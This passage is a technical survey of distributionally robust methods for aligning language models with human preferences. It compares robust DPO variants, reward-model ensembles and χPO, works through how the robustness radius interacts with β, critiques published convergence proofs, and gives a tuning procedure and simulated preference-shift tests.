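Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 3 and two give it −1. The mean is 2.2. At β = 1, the exact formula gives 0.54 and the normal approximation gives 0.78. At β = 0.1, they give −0.84 and −12.0. Hahami and colleagues, whose paper is purely theoretical, recommend the approximation for small ensembles, though they note that it can fall below the lowest score when β is small. With β = 0.1, a common value, the exact formula seems safer. Neither version helps if all ten models overrate the same response, because their agreement leaves nothing to penalize.

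Robust optimization can also be too pessimistic about rewards. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lets the rewards of all responses to a prompt change by a total of δ. The worst case lowers the reward of the most likely response, so ordinary DRO subtracts δ times the largest response probability from the expected reward, which favors spreading probability across responses. The paper instead minimizes worst-case regret, the gap in expected reward between the policy and the best policy under the same changed rewards. For three responses with learned rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and δ = 2, ordinary DRO splits the probability equally between the first two, while the regret version gives them 75% and 25%.

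In the paper's experiments, a separate "gold" reward model stood in for true quality. The regret version reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for group relative policy optimization, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for ordinary DRO. The regret version requires little new code because it only adds a bonus to responses with a high learned reward but a low probability.

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) does not use a rewardunction. If most judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function can represent their preferences. The method instead trains a policy to win comparisons against the worst-case opponent, under the worst-case preference probabilities in a KL ball. All pairs of responses share one radius, which makes the exact problem hard to compute, so the method optimizes a lower bound on it. In a summarization task,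 outside language model judges preferred its outputs to those of NashMD, a non-robust method of the same kind, in five of six configurations.

A hybrid design keeps the policy loss but uses a second model to limit the worst case. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* trains small classifiers to recognize human-preferred responses. Before the KL reweighting, the method multiplies each example's loss by a factor computed from the classifiers' outputs, so a high-loss example gains less weight if its responses look unlike the preferred ones. On HH, this raised DPO's win rate from 72.9% to 75.4% with Llama-8B. With Mistral-7B, the gain was only 0.6 points, well within the noise, and rDPO did better. The classifiers learn from the same labels as DPO, so they can't be relied on to catch systematic labeling errors.

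### Conditions that favor each design

Robust DPO is the natural choice when the dataset is fixed and there is no trustworthy reward function, provided the trained policy's responses stay close to those in the dataset. Users should still have judges rate samples from the trained policy, because the training loss can't reveal problems with responses outside the dataset.

A robust reward model makes more sense when a developer needs a reward model anyway, for instance to rank candidate responses or train several policies, and can collect new judgments on those policies' responses. The results on RewardBench support using a radius of 0.2 or less and doing several training runs. Also taking the worst case over prompts is worthwhile only if rewards are comparable across prompts.

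DRO-REBEL suits tasks where a program can check the answer, because the reward is then also reliable on new responses. With a learned reward, capping large reward differences would keep a single error from dominating a batch. If errors on new responses are the main concern, an ensemble or the regret method addresses them more directly than reweighting does. If the judges are expected to change, sampling more responses doesn't help, because a reward function fitted to the old judges will score those responses by the old judges' preferences.

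## Setting the radius together with the KL-regularization strength

In DPO, a larger β already keeps the policy closer to the reference. Robust methods add a second setting, either a radius ρ or a temperature τ. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.01 for all their Llama runs, and Jian and Yang used β = 0.1 throughout, so neither paper shows how β interacts with ρ or τ. In methods that cover label uncertainty, both settings limit how far the policy moves. In KL reweighting, a smaller τ can keep the policy closer to the reference or move it further away, depending on whether similar pairs have the same labels.

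### Label uncertainty and β limit the same gap

TPO's label penalty gives each recorded pair a target margin of log[(1 − ρ)/ρ]. The margin is β times the log-ratio gap, so the target gap is log[(1 − ρ)/ρ]/β. The gap is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the probability ratio by e, or about 2.72.

| Label radius ρ | Target margin | Target gap, β = 0.01 | Target gap, β = 0.1 | Target gap, β = 0.5 |
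|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5.29 | 529 | 53 | 10.6 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 294 | 29 | 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 139 | 14 | 2.8 |

A gap of 29 nats can come from modest changes in the probability of each token. If a preferred response of 200 tokens accounted for the whole gap, the probability of each token would rise by 16% on average.

The radius and the KL strength β are together too cautious when the target gap is too small to change what the model writes. Suppose the reference policy makes a bad response 100 times as likely as a good one. The policy then needs a gap of 4.6 nats to make them equally likely. With β = 0.5, a label radius of 0.05 allows this, but a radius of 0.2 sets the target at 2.8 nats, which leaves the bad response six times as likely. At β = 0.01, the target may be so large that training never gets near it. A radius of 0.05 then only reduces the slope of the loss slightly,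 from 0.475 to 0.425 at a margin of 0.1.

A larger β can't replace the label radius, though. If all labels agree and ρ is zero, DPO has no finite best margin at any β. When similar pairs have conflicting labels, DPO's best margin is finite even without the radius, so the radius matters less. If a share p of the labels favors one response, TPO's best margin M satisfies σ(M) = p(1 − ρ). For p = 0.88, a radius of 0.05 lowers M only from 2.0 to 1.6.

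### KL reweighting depends on β divided by τ

KLDPO gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(ℓ/τ). Near zero margin, the loss ℓ is about log 2 − M/2. If one pair's log-ratio gap is Δ nats smaller than another's, its loss is therefore higher by about βΔ/2, and the ratio of their weights is

exp(βΔ/2τ)

With β = 0.01 and τ = 0.005, as in some of Xu and colleagues' Llama runs, each nat that a pair is behind multiplies its weight by e, so a pair 3 nats behind gets about 20 times the weight. With β = 0.1 and the same τ, each nat would multiply the weight by about 22,000.

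The implied KL radius is roughly β² · variance(h)/(8τ²), where h is the log-ratio gap. For the same gaps, doubling β quadruples the radius. This matters most early in training, because Xu and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which rescales gradients, so the first steps produce similar gaps at any β. Varying β at a fixed τ therefore also varies the radius.

Other methods also depend on β. WDPO's implemented penalty contains the squared gradient of the margin, so for the same sensitivity of h and a margin near zero, the penalty is 100 times smaller at β = 0.01 than at β = 0.1. In Dr. DPO the effect on the weights is reversed, and a pair that is one nat behind gets about 5% less weight at β = 0.1 and β′ = 1. Wu and colleagues found that the best β′ falls as the share of flipped labels rises, but they recommend a default of 1.

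Whether KL reweighting adds to the caution from β depends on the labels. If a hard pair's label agrees with those of similar pairs, the extra weight moves the policy further on that pair than DPO would at the same β. If similar pairs have conflicting labels, the minority labels have the higher loss and gain weight, which shrinks the margin. For a share p of labels in favor of one response, KLDPO minimizes

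p · exp(ℓ(M)/τ) + (1 − p) · exp(ℓ(−M)/τ)

and the best margin is

M = [τ/(1 + τ)] · log[p/(1 − p)]

DPO's best margin is log[p/(1 − p)]. On such pairs, KLDPO's target gap is therefore the same as DPO's with β replaced by β(1 + 1/τ). This equivalence is exact if the policy can fit each set of similar pairs separately and the weights are computed from the full dataset. The next table applies both formulas to Xu and colleagues' Llama settings, all with β = 0.01.

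| Model size | τ | Weight factor per nat | β that gives DPO the same gap on conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.11 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 1.11 | 0.21 |
| 8B | 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.01 |
| 3B and 8B | 0.005 | 2.72 | 2.01 |

For a 90–10 split, the target gap is 1.1 nats under KLDPO with τ = 0.005, compared with 220 nats under DPO at the same β.

### A missing comparison

On Llama models, Xu and colleagues compared KLDPO with DPO only at β = 0.01. Jian and Yang ran DPO at β = 0.1 on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and evaluated it on the same six benchmarks.

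| Benchmark | DPO, β = 0.01 (Xu) | KLDPO, β = 0.01, τ = 0.01 (Xu) | DPO, β = 0.1 (Jian and Yang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 62 | 75 | 75.4 |
| BBH | 50 | 51 | 51.1 |
| MATH | 3 | 22 | 19.5 |
| GPQA | 29 | 31 | 30.0 |
| MuSR | 44 | 36 | 38.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 33 | 37 | 36.8 |

DPO with the larger β is within three points of KLDPO on every benchmark. This suggests that much of KLDPO's advantage on this model could come from staying closer to the reference, which ordinary DPO can also do. However, the comparison is confounded because the two groups used different prompts and learning rates. The explanation also fits the 3-billion-parameter model less well, where KLDPO scored 74 on IFEval, compared with 55 for DPO at β = 0.01 and 61.5 at β = 0.1. Running DPO at several values of β on the same data would show how much of KLDPO's advantage β explains.

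### Two readings of β as protection

Wu and colleagues derive an optimal β that falls as a radius η grows:

β = √(variance of the reward under π_ref / 2η)

Here η is the largest KL divergence allowed between the policy and the reference policy. The formula comes from the same expansion as the small-radius approximation for KL reweighting. It is exact for normally distributed rewards and otherwise accurate only when η is small. Wu and colleagues call η a robustness radius, but it doesn't describe a set of data distributions. The optimization picks the policy with the highest reward within this limit, so a larger η lets the policy move further from the reference.

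That freedom is useful when the reference policy is poor. Before applying DPO, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, some of which were low-quality text generated by the original GPT-2-large. When all the fine-tuning data were low quality, β = 0.01 gave better results than β = 0.1. On HH, they mixed rejected responses into the fine-tuning data, and the best β fell as their share rose.

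Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that stronger regularization gives more protection. (Their β is the inverse of DPO's, so the formulas here use DPO's.) Let e(y) be the amount by which the learned reward overrates response y, with negative values for underrated responses. Suppose the errors satisfy

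average of exp(e/β) under π_ref ≤ 1

Then the policy's true expected reward is at least its learned expected reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The KL-regularized objective is already the worst-case expected reward over this set of reward errors. The set allows the learned reward to overrate a response with reference probability p by at most β log(1/p), so it allows larger errors on rarer responses. It also requires underrated responses to balance the overrated ones.

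For a given policy, the worst-case error in the learned reward is e(y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which is DPO's implicit reward up to a constant for each prompt. An implicit reward margin of 3 therefore means that, in the worst case, the learned reward overrates the preferred response by 3 relative to the other.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with an agent that earns 5 points for reaching a goal on a grid and loses 1 for stepping in water. The most strongly regularized policy tolerated the largest changes in reward, but it had the lowest regularized objective. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) presents an earlier version of the theory. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) also proves the converse, that optimizing against uncertain rewards is a form of policy regularization.

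The two readings are compatible because they concern different sources of error. For the following table, we assume that rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| β | KL divergence from the reference (Wu and colleagues' η) | Largest covered overrating of a response with reference probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
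| 0.5 | 2 | 2.3 |

Lowering β lets the policy move further from a bad reference but leaves it less protected against a bad reward. A small β therefore makes sense when the reference is poor and the labels are good, while a larger one is safer when the labels are unreliable. In Wu and colleagues' film-review experiment with 40% of the labels flipped, lowering β did not restore performance to the level reached with clean labels. When both the reference and the labels are poor, no value of β solves both problems, and improving the reference first with more supervised fine-tuning is better.

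Neither quantity in the table is the data radius ρ. A policy can stay very close to its reference and still do badly when its users change.

### χPO limits how much probabilities can rise

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization, where a policy exploits errors in what it learned from limited data. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty on the divergence between the policy and the reference. (Earlier sections applied chi-squared to the data weights or the label probabilities.)

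Write u for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Adding half the chi-squared divergence to the KL term changes the solution of the RLHF problem so that the reward equals β(u + log u) plus a constant for the prompt. The margin becomes

M = β[(u⁺ + log u⁺) − (u⁻ + log u⁻)]

where u⁺ belongs to the preferred response and u⁻ to the other. Replacing log u with u + log u is a one-line change to DPO.

A label radius of 0.05 gives a target margin of 2.94. With β = 0.1 and the rejected response kept at its reference probability, DPO reaches this margin only when the preferred response is 6 trillion times as likely as under the reference policy, while χPO reaches it at 27 times. If the preferred response keeps its reference probability instead, both methods lower the log-probability of the rejected response by about 28 or 29 nats. The extra regularization in χPO therefore acts almost entirely on increases in probability,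 and a policy exploits an overrated response by raising its probability.

χPO's guarantee depends on single-policy concentrability. The data must cover the responses of the policy one hopes to match, but not those of every possible policy. This addresses gaps in the training data and gives no protection if the judges or prompts change later. One could combine χPO with TPO's label penalty, which depends only on the margin, but β would need retuning because the same value now allows much less movement.

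### Ordinary validation data favor a radius of zero

Held-out data from the training distribution, which most model selection uses, is the wrong test for choosing a radius, because ordinary DPO already minimizes the average loss on that distribution.

Suppose 90% of the training pairs come from a group that prefers short answers 80% of the time. The other 10% come from a group that prefers detailed answers 80% of the time, and this group's share will grow to 50% in deployment. The policy can't tell the groups apart, so it learns a single margin in favor of short answers.

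| Method | Margin | Loss on the training mix | Loss on the deployment mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1.05 | 0.573 | 0.824 |
| Partly robust | 0.50 | 0.604 | 0.724 |
| Group radius of 0.40 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Tuning the radius on validation data with the same mix as the training data would lead to ordinary DPO, which does worst in deployment. With a small dataset, it can still lead to a positive radius if robustness reduces overfitting, but that radius reflects the sample size and is of little use for estimating the expected shift.

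Jian and Yang selected TPO's settings by average accuracy on validation data without any shift. This criterion tends to favor a radius of zero, but their search ranges excluded zero for all three radii. They acknowledge that choosing the radii in a principled way is still an open problem.

### A tuning procedure

1. **Build held-out data with the expected shift.** For a growing group, reweight held-out pairs to the expected share. For new judges, collect new labels. For drift over time, train on older pairs and validate on newer ones. Keep a second held-out set with the original mix, and save another example of the shift, such as a later month, for the final test.
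2. **Run controls without added robustness.** Train ordinary DPO at several values of β, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and evaluate the reference policy too. Save intermediate checkpoints, since stopping early also limits how far the policy moves. In Xu and colleagues' runs with 1 billion parameters, stopping DPO after two epochs instead of six raised benchmark scores by at most two points.
3. **Add the radius to the grid.** Three nonzero radii at each of four values of β make 16 runs, including the controls. For KL reweighting, hold ρ fixed and solve for τ, so that a change in β doesn't also change the radius. TPO has too many settings for a full grid. Jian and Yang's search ranges contain 640 combinations even with β fixed and the same radii for every group. It is more practical to vary one radius at a time, starting with the label radius, which had the most influence in their sensitivity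 tests.
4. **Limit how uneven the weights can become.** A shift with chi-squared divergence D leaves an effective sample size of 1/(1 + D) of the batch. Discard reweighting runs that stay well below this share.
5. **Choose on the shifted data.** Decide beforehand how much performance on the original mix is worth giving up, then take the best setting within that limit. Use the ordinary loss, accuracy and judgments of generated responses. The robust training loss is no help, because each radius defines a different maximum.
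6. **Repeat the finalists.** Compare the best robust setting with the best DPO setting at any β, using at least three random seeds for each. The standard deviation of TPO's worst-group accuracy reached 2.8 points over three seeds in Jian and Yang's experiments, so a gain of one point in a single run means little.

The limit in the fourth step also gives a starting value for τ. If the losses are roughly normal with standard deviation s, KL weights leave an effective share of exp(−s²/τ²). Setting this equal to 1/(1 + D) gives the smallest suitable temperature:

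τ = s/√log(1 + D)

| Expected shift | Chi-squared divergence | Smallest effective share | Smallest τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example group, 10% to 50% | 1.78 | 36% | 1.0 s |
| English prompts, 80% to 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 1.5 s |
| ChatGPT messages unrelated to work, 53% to 70% | 0.12 | 89% | 3.0 s |

The rule works well for the five-pair example, even though those losses are far from normal. Their standard deviation is 0.77, and setting τ to that value leaves an effective share of 37%. Because s changes during training, one should recompute τ or keep checking the effective sample size.

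### Signs that the radius is too large

- The ordinary loss rises on both held-out sets. A useful radius should improve performance on the shifted set in return for any loss on the original one.
- Ordinary DPO with a larger β does just as well on the shifted set. The radius is then probably just another way of keeping the policy close to the reference.
- With a label-uncertainty method, the held-out loss settles near 0.693 and the model's responses are hard to distinguish from the reference policy's. DPO-PRO allows a check before training: count the pairs whose soft labels are close enough to 0.5 to make the best margin zero.
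- Results vary widely between seeds, as they did for Mandal and colleagues' reward models at large radii.

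## What the convergence and worst-case loss guarantees establish

Theorems about robust DPO provide three kinds of guarantees. An optimization guarantee shows that training gets close to the smallest possible robust loss. An estimation guarantee shows that the robust minimizer computed from n pairs is close to the one for the whole population. A deployment guarantee limits the loss in deployment if the deployment distribution lies in the ambiguity set. None of them implies the others. For example, training can reach the exact minimum on 100 unrepresentative pairs, and a perfectly estimated robust minimizer can still have a high loss.

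### The n^(−1/4) theorem

Xu and colleagues prove estimation guarantees for log-linear policies, in which the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)). Here ψ is a fixed vector of d features with length at most 1, and the parameter vector θ has length at most B. Write v for the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in a pair. The main assumption is coverage: for every direction u of length 1 and every distribution in the ball, the average of (u·v)² is at least some λ > 0. (This λ is not the multiplier in the dual formulas.)

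For WDPO, with probability at least 1 − δ,

squared parameter error ≤ [K/(γλ)] · √(8 log(2/δ)/n)

where K = log(1 + exp(4βB)) is the largest loss a pair can have, and γ = β²σ(4βB)σ(−4βB) is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss. The squared error falls like 1/√n and the error itself like n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many pairs.

The proof has three steps:

1. **Duality.** For each price of distance in the dual formula, the population and the dataset differ only in the average of a function with values between 0 and K.
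2. **Concentration.** Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average of bounded quantities strays from its expectation, gives a difference of at most K√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).
3. **Strong convexity.** Margins can't exceed 4βB in size, so the loss on each pair has curvature of at least γ along v. Together with coverage, this makes the worst-case loss rise by at least (γλ/2) times the squared distance from its minimizer.

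The empirical minimizer's worst-case loss exceeds the minimum by at most twice the difference in the second step. Dividing by γλ/2 gives the theorem.

### A missing step in the proof

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a parameter chosen before the data are seen. Xu and colleagues prove their concentration result for a fixed θ and then apply it to the empirical minimizer, which depends on the same n pairs. Using the data to choose the parameter can invalidate the inequality. For example, a given fair coin tossed ten times lands heads every time with probability 1/1,024, but among 1,000 such coins there is a 62% chance that at least one lands heads every time.

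Sahu and Wells point out this gap, which also affects the dual variable. They close it in their proofs by covering the possible parameters with a fine grid, controlling all grid points at once, and limiting how much the loss can change between them. This adds a term of about d log n to log(2/δ), so the squared error is of order √(d/n), up to logarithms. The n^(−1/4) rate still holds, but the bound, which had appeared independent of the number of features, depends on it.

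### Putting numbers in

With β = 0.1, B = 1, λ = 0.1, n = 100,000 and 95% confidence, K is 0.913, γ is 0.0024, and the bound on the squared error is about 65. But two vectors of length at most 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the squared error can't exceed 4. The bound doesn't fall below 4 until n reaches about 27 million.

Changing β and B doesn't make the bound informative. The ratio of the bound to the largest possible squared error, 4B², depends only on the product βB. Even at the best value of βB, about 0.44, the bound is still 3.4 times 4B², and reducing it to 4B² takes about 1.2 million pairs.

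These figures also use an optimistic value of λ. Feature differences have length at most 2, so the coverage values over d perpendicular directions sum to at most 4, and λ can't exceed 4/d. A value of 0.1 is therefore possible only with 40 features or fewer. With 768 features, λ is at most 0.0052, and the bound in the first example rises from 65 to at least 1,250. Sahu and Wells describe this hidden dependence on dimension. With 40 features, adding the missing d log n term would also multiply the bound by about 11 if the other constants stayed the same.

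KLDPO has the same rate, with an extra factor of exp(L/τ_min) under the square root, where L is the largest loss and τ_min is the smallest temperature the dual problem allows. With B = 1 and the values β = 0.01 and τ = 0.005 used together in the Llama runs, this factor multiplies the bound by about 10³¹. Much of that comes from a loose step in the proof, which replaces the mean of exp(ℓ/τ) in a denominator with 1. Every loss in this example is at least 0.67, so the mean is far larger than 1. Keeping it would reduce the factor to about 3,000.

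### When coverage fails

Coverage must hold throughout the ball, which limits how large the radius can be. Suppose one feature records whether a response contains code, and the two responses differ on it in 10% of pairs. Deleting those pairs and spreading their weight over the rest leaves no coverage in that direction. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence of log(1/0.9), or about 0.105, from the original, so the theorem does not apply at any KL radius that large or larger.

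The radius of 0.51 from the earlier group example allows deleting 40% of the pairs, so coverage holds only if every feature direction distinguishes the responses in more than 40% of pairs. Few features of real text are that common. A Wasserstein ball can also remove coverage by moving the two responses in each pair together until their features match.

### Faster rates

For ordinary DPO, Xu and colleagues obtain a squared error of order d/n. The proven rate for WDPO and KLDPO is slower because the robust proof bounds how much sampling changes the loss, while the proof for ordinary DPO bounds how much it changes the slope. For example, the loss θ²/2 has its minimum at zero. If sampling changes its slope by at most 0.01, the minimizer moves by at most 0.01. If we know only that sampling changes the loss by at most 0.01, the minimizer could move by 0.2. No one has shown that WDPO or KLDPO needs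 the extra data that the slower rate implies.

However, a bound with a faster rate can still be too large to be useful. With 40 features and the other values from the first example, the bound for ordinary DPO is about 119, also well above 4. With 100 times as many pairs, it would fall to 1.2, while the robust bound would fall only from 65 to 6.5.

Sahu and Wells prove the d/n rate for the Wasserstein and KL versions of DRO-REBEL. In the Wasserstein case, strong convexity lets them bound the parameter error using the gradient error at the population minimizer. That point doesn't depend on the sample, so only the multiplier on the distance constraint, a single number, still needs uniform control. In the KL case, they use a localized analysis, which relies on loss differences varying little near the minimum, and handle the error in the temperature separately.

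The guarantees rest on demanding conditions, including coverage in every round of training. The Wasserstein proof also needs a bounded transport penalty and worst-case gradients that vary smoothly enough with it. This smoothness is hard to ensure for text because the worst-case wording can change abruptly as the penalty changes. The KL proof needs some noise in the reward differences, and its constant still contains an exponential in the largest loss divided by the smallest temperature.

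In these results, n is the number of pairs in one round. With B = 1, rewards on a similar scale, 40 features, coverage of 0.1, η = 0.01 and 40 rounds, the leading term of the Wasserstein bound is about 28 at 100,000 pairs per round, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Sahu and Wells write that robustness carries "no statistical efficiency cost", but the theorems support this only for the dependence on d and n. They also extend the fast rate to WDPO and KLDPO in their introduction, but only conjecture it for DPO losses in their conclusion. The proofs use the squared loss of REBEL, which has constant curvature, while the curvature of the DPO loss shrinks exponentially as margins grow.

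### The smallest group limits TPO

Jian and Yang prove a bound of order √(d/n_min) on TPO's squared error, where d is the number of features and n_min is the number of pairs in the smallest group. The WDPO theorem has no explicit term for the number of features. Adding pairs to the large groups doesn't improve TPO's rate, and cutting the smallest group to a hundredth of its size makes the bound ten times as large.

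Suppose the smallest of six groups has 5,000 pairs and the label radius is 0.05, with β, B, λ and the confidence level as before. The bound on the squared error then exceeds 360, even without the term for features, whose constant the theorem doesn't specify. The theorem uses the largest estimation error of any group, although a small group radius would keep a tiny group from getting much weight. A proof that used this limit on weight could give a tighter bound.

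### Reaching the robust minimum

Mandal and colleagues prove that, for total-variation DPO with log-linear policies, training gets within ε of the smallest robust loss, on average, in about 1/ε² steps with batches of about 1/ε² pairs. That is about 1/ε⁴ draws in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. With those factors included and all constants set to 1, an ε of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps with about 117,000 pairs each, or 1.2 billion draws.

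Batches have to be large because more training steps don't close the gap between the worst case within batches and the full worst case. With 64 pairs per batch, the bound on that gap is about 0.25 times a constant. The constant grows with the largest difference between the log-probabilities the reference policy gives two responses, which can be hundreds of nats when one response is much longer. The guarantee also applies to the average of all parameter vectors visited during training, not to the last one.

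Mandal and colleagues prove that the policy stage of robust RLHF needs only about log(1/ε) steps, but with batches of order 1/ε⁴. The proof assumes that every prompt in a batch keeps some minimum weight. Under total variation, the worst case removes all weight from the prompt with the highest value once the radius ρ reaches 1/n, where n is the batch size. For a batch of 64 that is 0.016, so the assumption fails at every nonzero radius in the experiments. They expect a stronger result with chi-squared, which keeps all weights positive at small radii.

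Limiting the uncertainty to labels makes optimization easier. Wu and colleagues' method for rankings needs only about 1/ε² draws to reach an error of ε, because each example has its own worst case and the batch can stay small. For pairs with B = 1 and features of length at most 1, their bound without sampling noise is 8/√T after T steps, so 640,000 steps guarantee an ε of 0.01. This result doesn't speed up the total-variation problem of Mandal and colleagues, which uses a different ambiguity set. When the policy generates the responses, the loss is no longer convex, and the guarantee is only that training gets close to a stationary point, where the slope is zero.

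The following table omits logarithms and constants.

| Source | Method | Guarantee | Main conditions besides log-linear policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Ordinary DPO | Squared parameter error of order d/n | Coverage in the dataset |
| Xu and colleagues | WDPO, KLDPO | Squared parameter error of order 1/√n as printed, √(d/n) with the gap closed | Coverage throughout the ball |
| Sahu and Wells | DRO-REBEL, Wasserstein and KL | Squared parameter error of order d/n in each round | Coverage throughout the ball in every round; further conditions on the dual problem |
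| Jian and Yang | TPO with a fixed price | Squared parameter error of order √(d/n_min) | Coverage at the perturbed prompts for all allowed group shares |
| Mandal and colleagues | Total-variation DPO | Robust loss within ε after 1/ε⁴ draws | Batches of order 1/ε² |
| Wu and colleagues | Label-robust ranking loss | Robust loss within ε after 1/ε² draws | Responses fixed in advance |

### From loss to misranked pairs

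The deployment guarantee follows from the definition of the worst case, so it holds for any policy, however it was trained. But users care about the loss only for what it indicates, such as whether the policy ranks responses correctly.

A pair with a margin of zero or less has a loss of at least log 2, and no loss is negative. The average loss is therefore at least log 2 times the share of such pairs, so

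share of misranked pairs ≤ average loss / log 2

If the worst-case loss is 0.35, up to 50% of pairs could be misranked in deployment. Guaranteeing that at most 10% are misranked requires a worst-case loss of 0.069, which corresponds to a margin of about 2.6 on every pair. At a loss of 0.693, where training starts, the bound is 100%.

Disagreement among judges often makes a low loss impossible. If 88% of judges prefer one response in every pair, even a policy that matches their preferences exactly has a loss of about 0.37. The upper bound on the share of misranked pairs is then 53%, although the true share is 12%. Similarly, TPO's robust loss can't fall below 0.199 with a label radius of 0.05, so the lowest bound it can guarantee is 29%.

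In the five-pair example, the worst-case loss at a chi-squared radius of 0.25 is 1.04, which exceeds log 2 and so gives no information about ranking. Even a good bound on ranking wouldn't determine what the policy generates, because it covers only pairs of given responses.

### Neural policies and approximate training

Xu et al. and Sahu and Wells both remark that their analysis extends to sufficiently smooth neural networks. This is doubtful for the bound on parameter error. With a log-linear policy, the log-ratio gap is linear in θ, which makes the DPO loss convex. In a neural network, the gap is nonlinear in θ, which adds a possibly negative term to the curvature of the loss. Smoothness limits the size of that term but not its sign. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections also changes the parameters but not the policy, so a network usually has many equally good minimizers,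 whereas a strongly convex loss has only one.

Training only the last layer of a language model doesn't make the log-linear assumption hold, because the model normalizes its probabilities at every token, and the normalizing terms for two different responses don't cancel. In the log-linear theory they do cancel, because it normalizes once over all complete responses.

The optimization guarantees also weaken when the reward model is nonconvex. Mandal and colleagues expect training to reach only a stationary point in that case, unless a further condition rules out flat regions where the loss is high. In their experiments, they used PPO instead of the natural policy gradient algorithm from their theory.

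The estimation theorems apply to exact minimizers of exact worst-case losses. In practice, KLDPO fixes the temperature and computes weights within batches, and WDPO replaces the worst case with a gradient penalty. The TPO theorem is closer to the code because both fix the penalty coefficient on perturbations, but the theorem assumes an exact search with no limit on the size of each perturbation. So none of these theorems gives a numerical guarantee for the language models in the experiments.

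### A bound from held-out pairs

We can get a useful bound without analyzing the training. Once training ends, the policy is fixed, so concentration for a fixed parameter is enough to evaluate it on new pairs. Any multiplier in the Wasserstein dual formula gives a valid upper bound, so we can choose the multiplier on the training data and then compute the bound on held-out pairs. For the log-linear example, 10,000 held-out pairs would determine the average in that formula to within 0.012. The remaining difficulty is the search over texts, which must find the exact maximum or overestimate it.

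The dual formula for a KL ball gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss at any temperature τ. On the five pairs with ρ = 0.105 and τ = 1, the bound is 1.13, compared with the exact worst-case loss of 1.04.

A neural policy can have a very large loss on a few pairs, so its average loss is harder to bound from a sample. The share of pairs it misranks is easier to bound, because each pair counts as either 0 or 1. If a policy misranks 200 of 2,000 held-out pairs, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 12.7% on the share it misranks in the population, with 95% confidence.

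The worst-case shift moves as much weight as the radius ρ allows to the misranked pairs. If their share is e, it can rise to e + ρ under total variation and to e + √(ρe(1 − e)) under chi-squared, up to a maximum of 1. Under KL, it can rise until the divergence between the new and old shares equals ρ. In the next table, the policy misranks 10% of pairs in the population, and the radii are the smallest that contain three of the earlier shifts.

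| Shift that sets the radius | KL | Total variation | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages unrelated to work, 53% to 70% | 22% | 27% | 20% |
| English prompts, 80% to 50% | 35% | 40% | 33% |
| Example group, 10% to 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

These figures are much more informative than those obtained by dividing the worst-case loss by log 2, but the only property of the policy they depend on is its ordinary error rate. In any of these balls, the policy that misranks the fewest pairs on average also has the best worst-case guarantee. Robust training can therefore improve the guarantee only by lowering the ordinary error rate, the degenerate outcome Hu and colleagues described in 2018.

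If the ambiguity set is built from groups, misranked pairs can gain weight only along with the rest of their group. Suppose the group that will grow from 10% to 50% of the data has an error rate of 40%, and everyone else has 6.7%. The average error is 10% now and would be 23% after the shift, compared with 50% if the misranked pairs alone gained five times their weight. A robust policy with error rates of 25% for that group and 9% for everyone else would have a slightly higher average error today, at 10.6%, but a lower one after the shift, at 17%.

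## Testing under simulated preference shift

The theorems don't establish whether a robust model does better than an ordinary one under a particular shift, so experiments are needed. Real preferences change slowly, and rarely one factor at a time. Researchers therefore simulate the shift, usually by using a reward model to judge responses and changing how it scores them between training and testing.

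### Four ways to make a shift

The most common method mixes two reward functions, r₁ and r₂. The training labels come from

r_α = α · r₁ + (1 − α) · r₂

at one value of α, and the test uses other values. The prompts and responses can stay the same, so only the judge's choices change. A geometric version uses r₁^α · r₂^(1−α), which is high only if both rewards are high. At α = 0.5, a text that scores 0.01 for anger and 0.9 for fear gets 0.46 under the first formula and 0.09 under the geometric one.

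Testing on unseen objectives requires a reward model with many outputs. ArmoRM, for example, gives a response 19 scores for qualities such as honesty, coherence and verbosity. Researchers can train on labels from two of these scores and test on others. They can also change the shares of different groups in the test data, or replace words in the prompts with synonyms.

Some tests in earlier sections measure something other than performance under preference shift. The benchmarks of Mandal and colleagues change the tasks more than the judges, and TPO's label-reversal test corrupts the training labels but leaves the test labels clean.

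### GPT-2 between fear and anger

Xu and colleagues ran the mixing test on the Emotion dataset, which contains short social-media texts. They trained a GPT-2 classifier to score, from 0 to 1, how strongly a text expresses each of five emotions. A second GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same texts, generated two continuations from the first four tokens of each text. The training preferences were based on a mixed reward with weights of 0.1 on anger and 0.9 on fear. After 40 epochs of training at β = 0.1, they varied α, the weight on anger, from 0 to 1 and measured the average mixed reward of newly generated texts.

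DPO did best near the training mix and much worse as the mix shifted toward anger. WDPO and KLDPO stayed fairly level over the whole range and beat DPO under shift, with both kinds of mixing.

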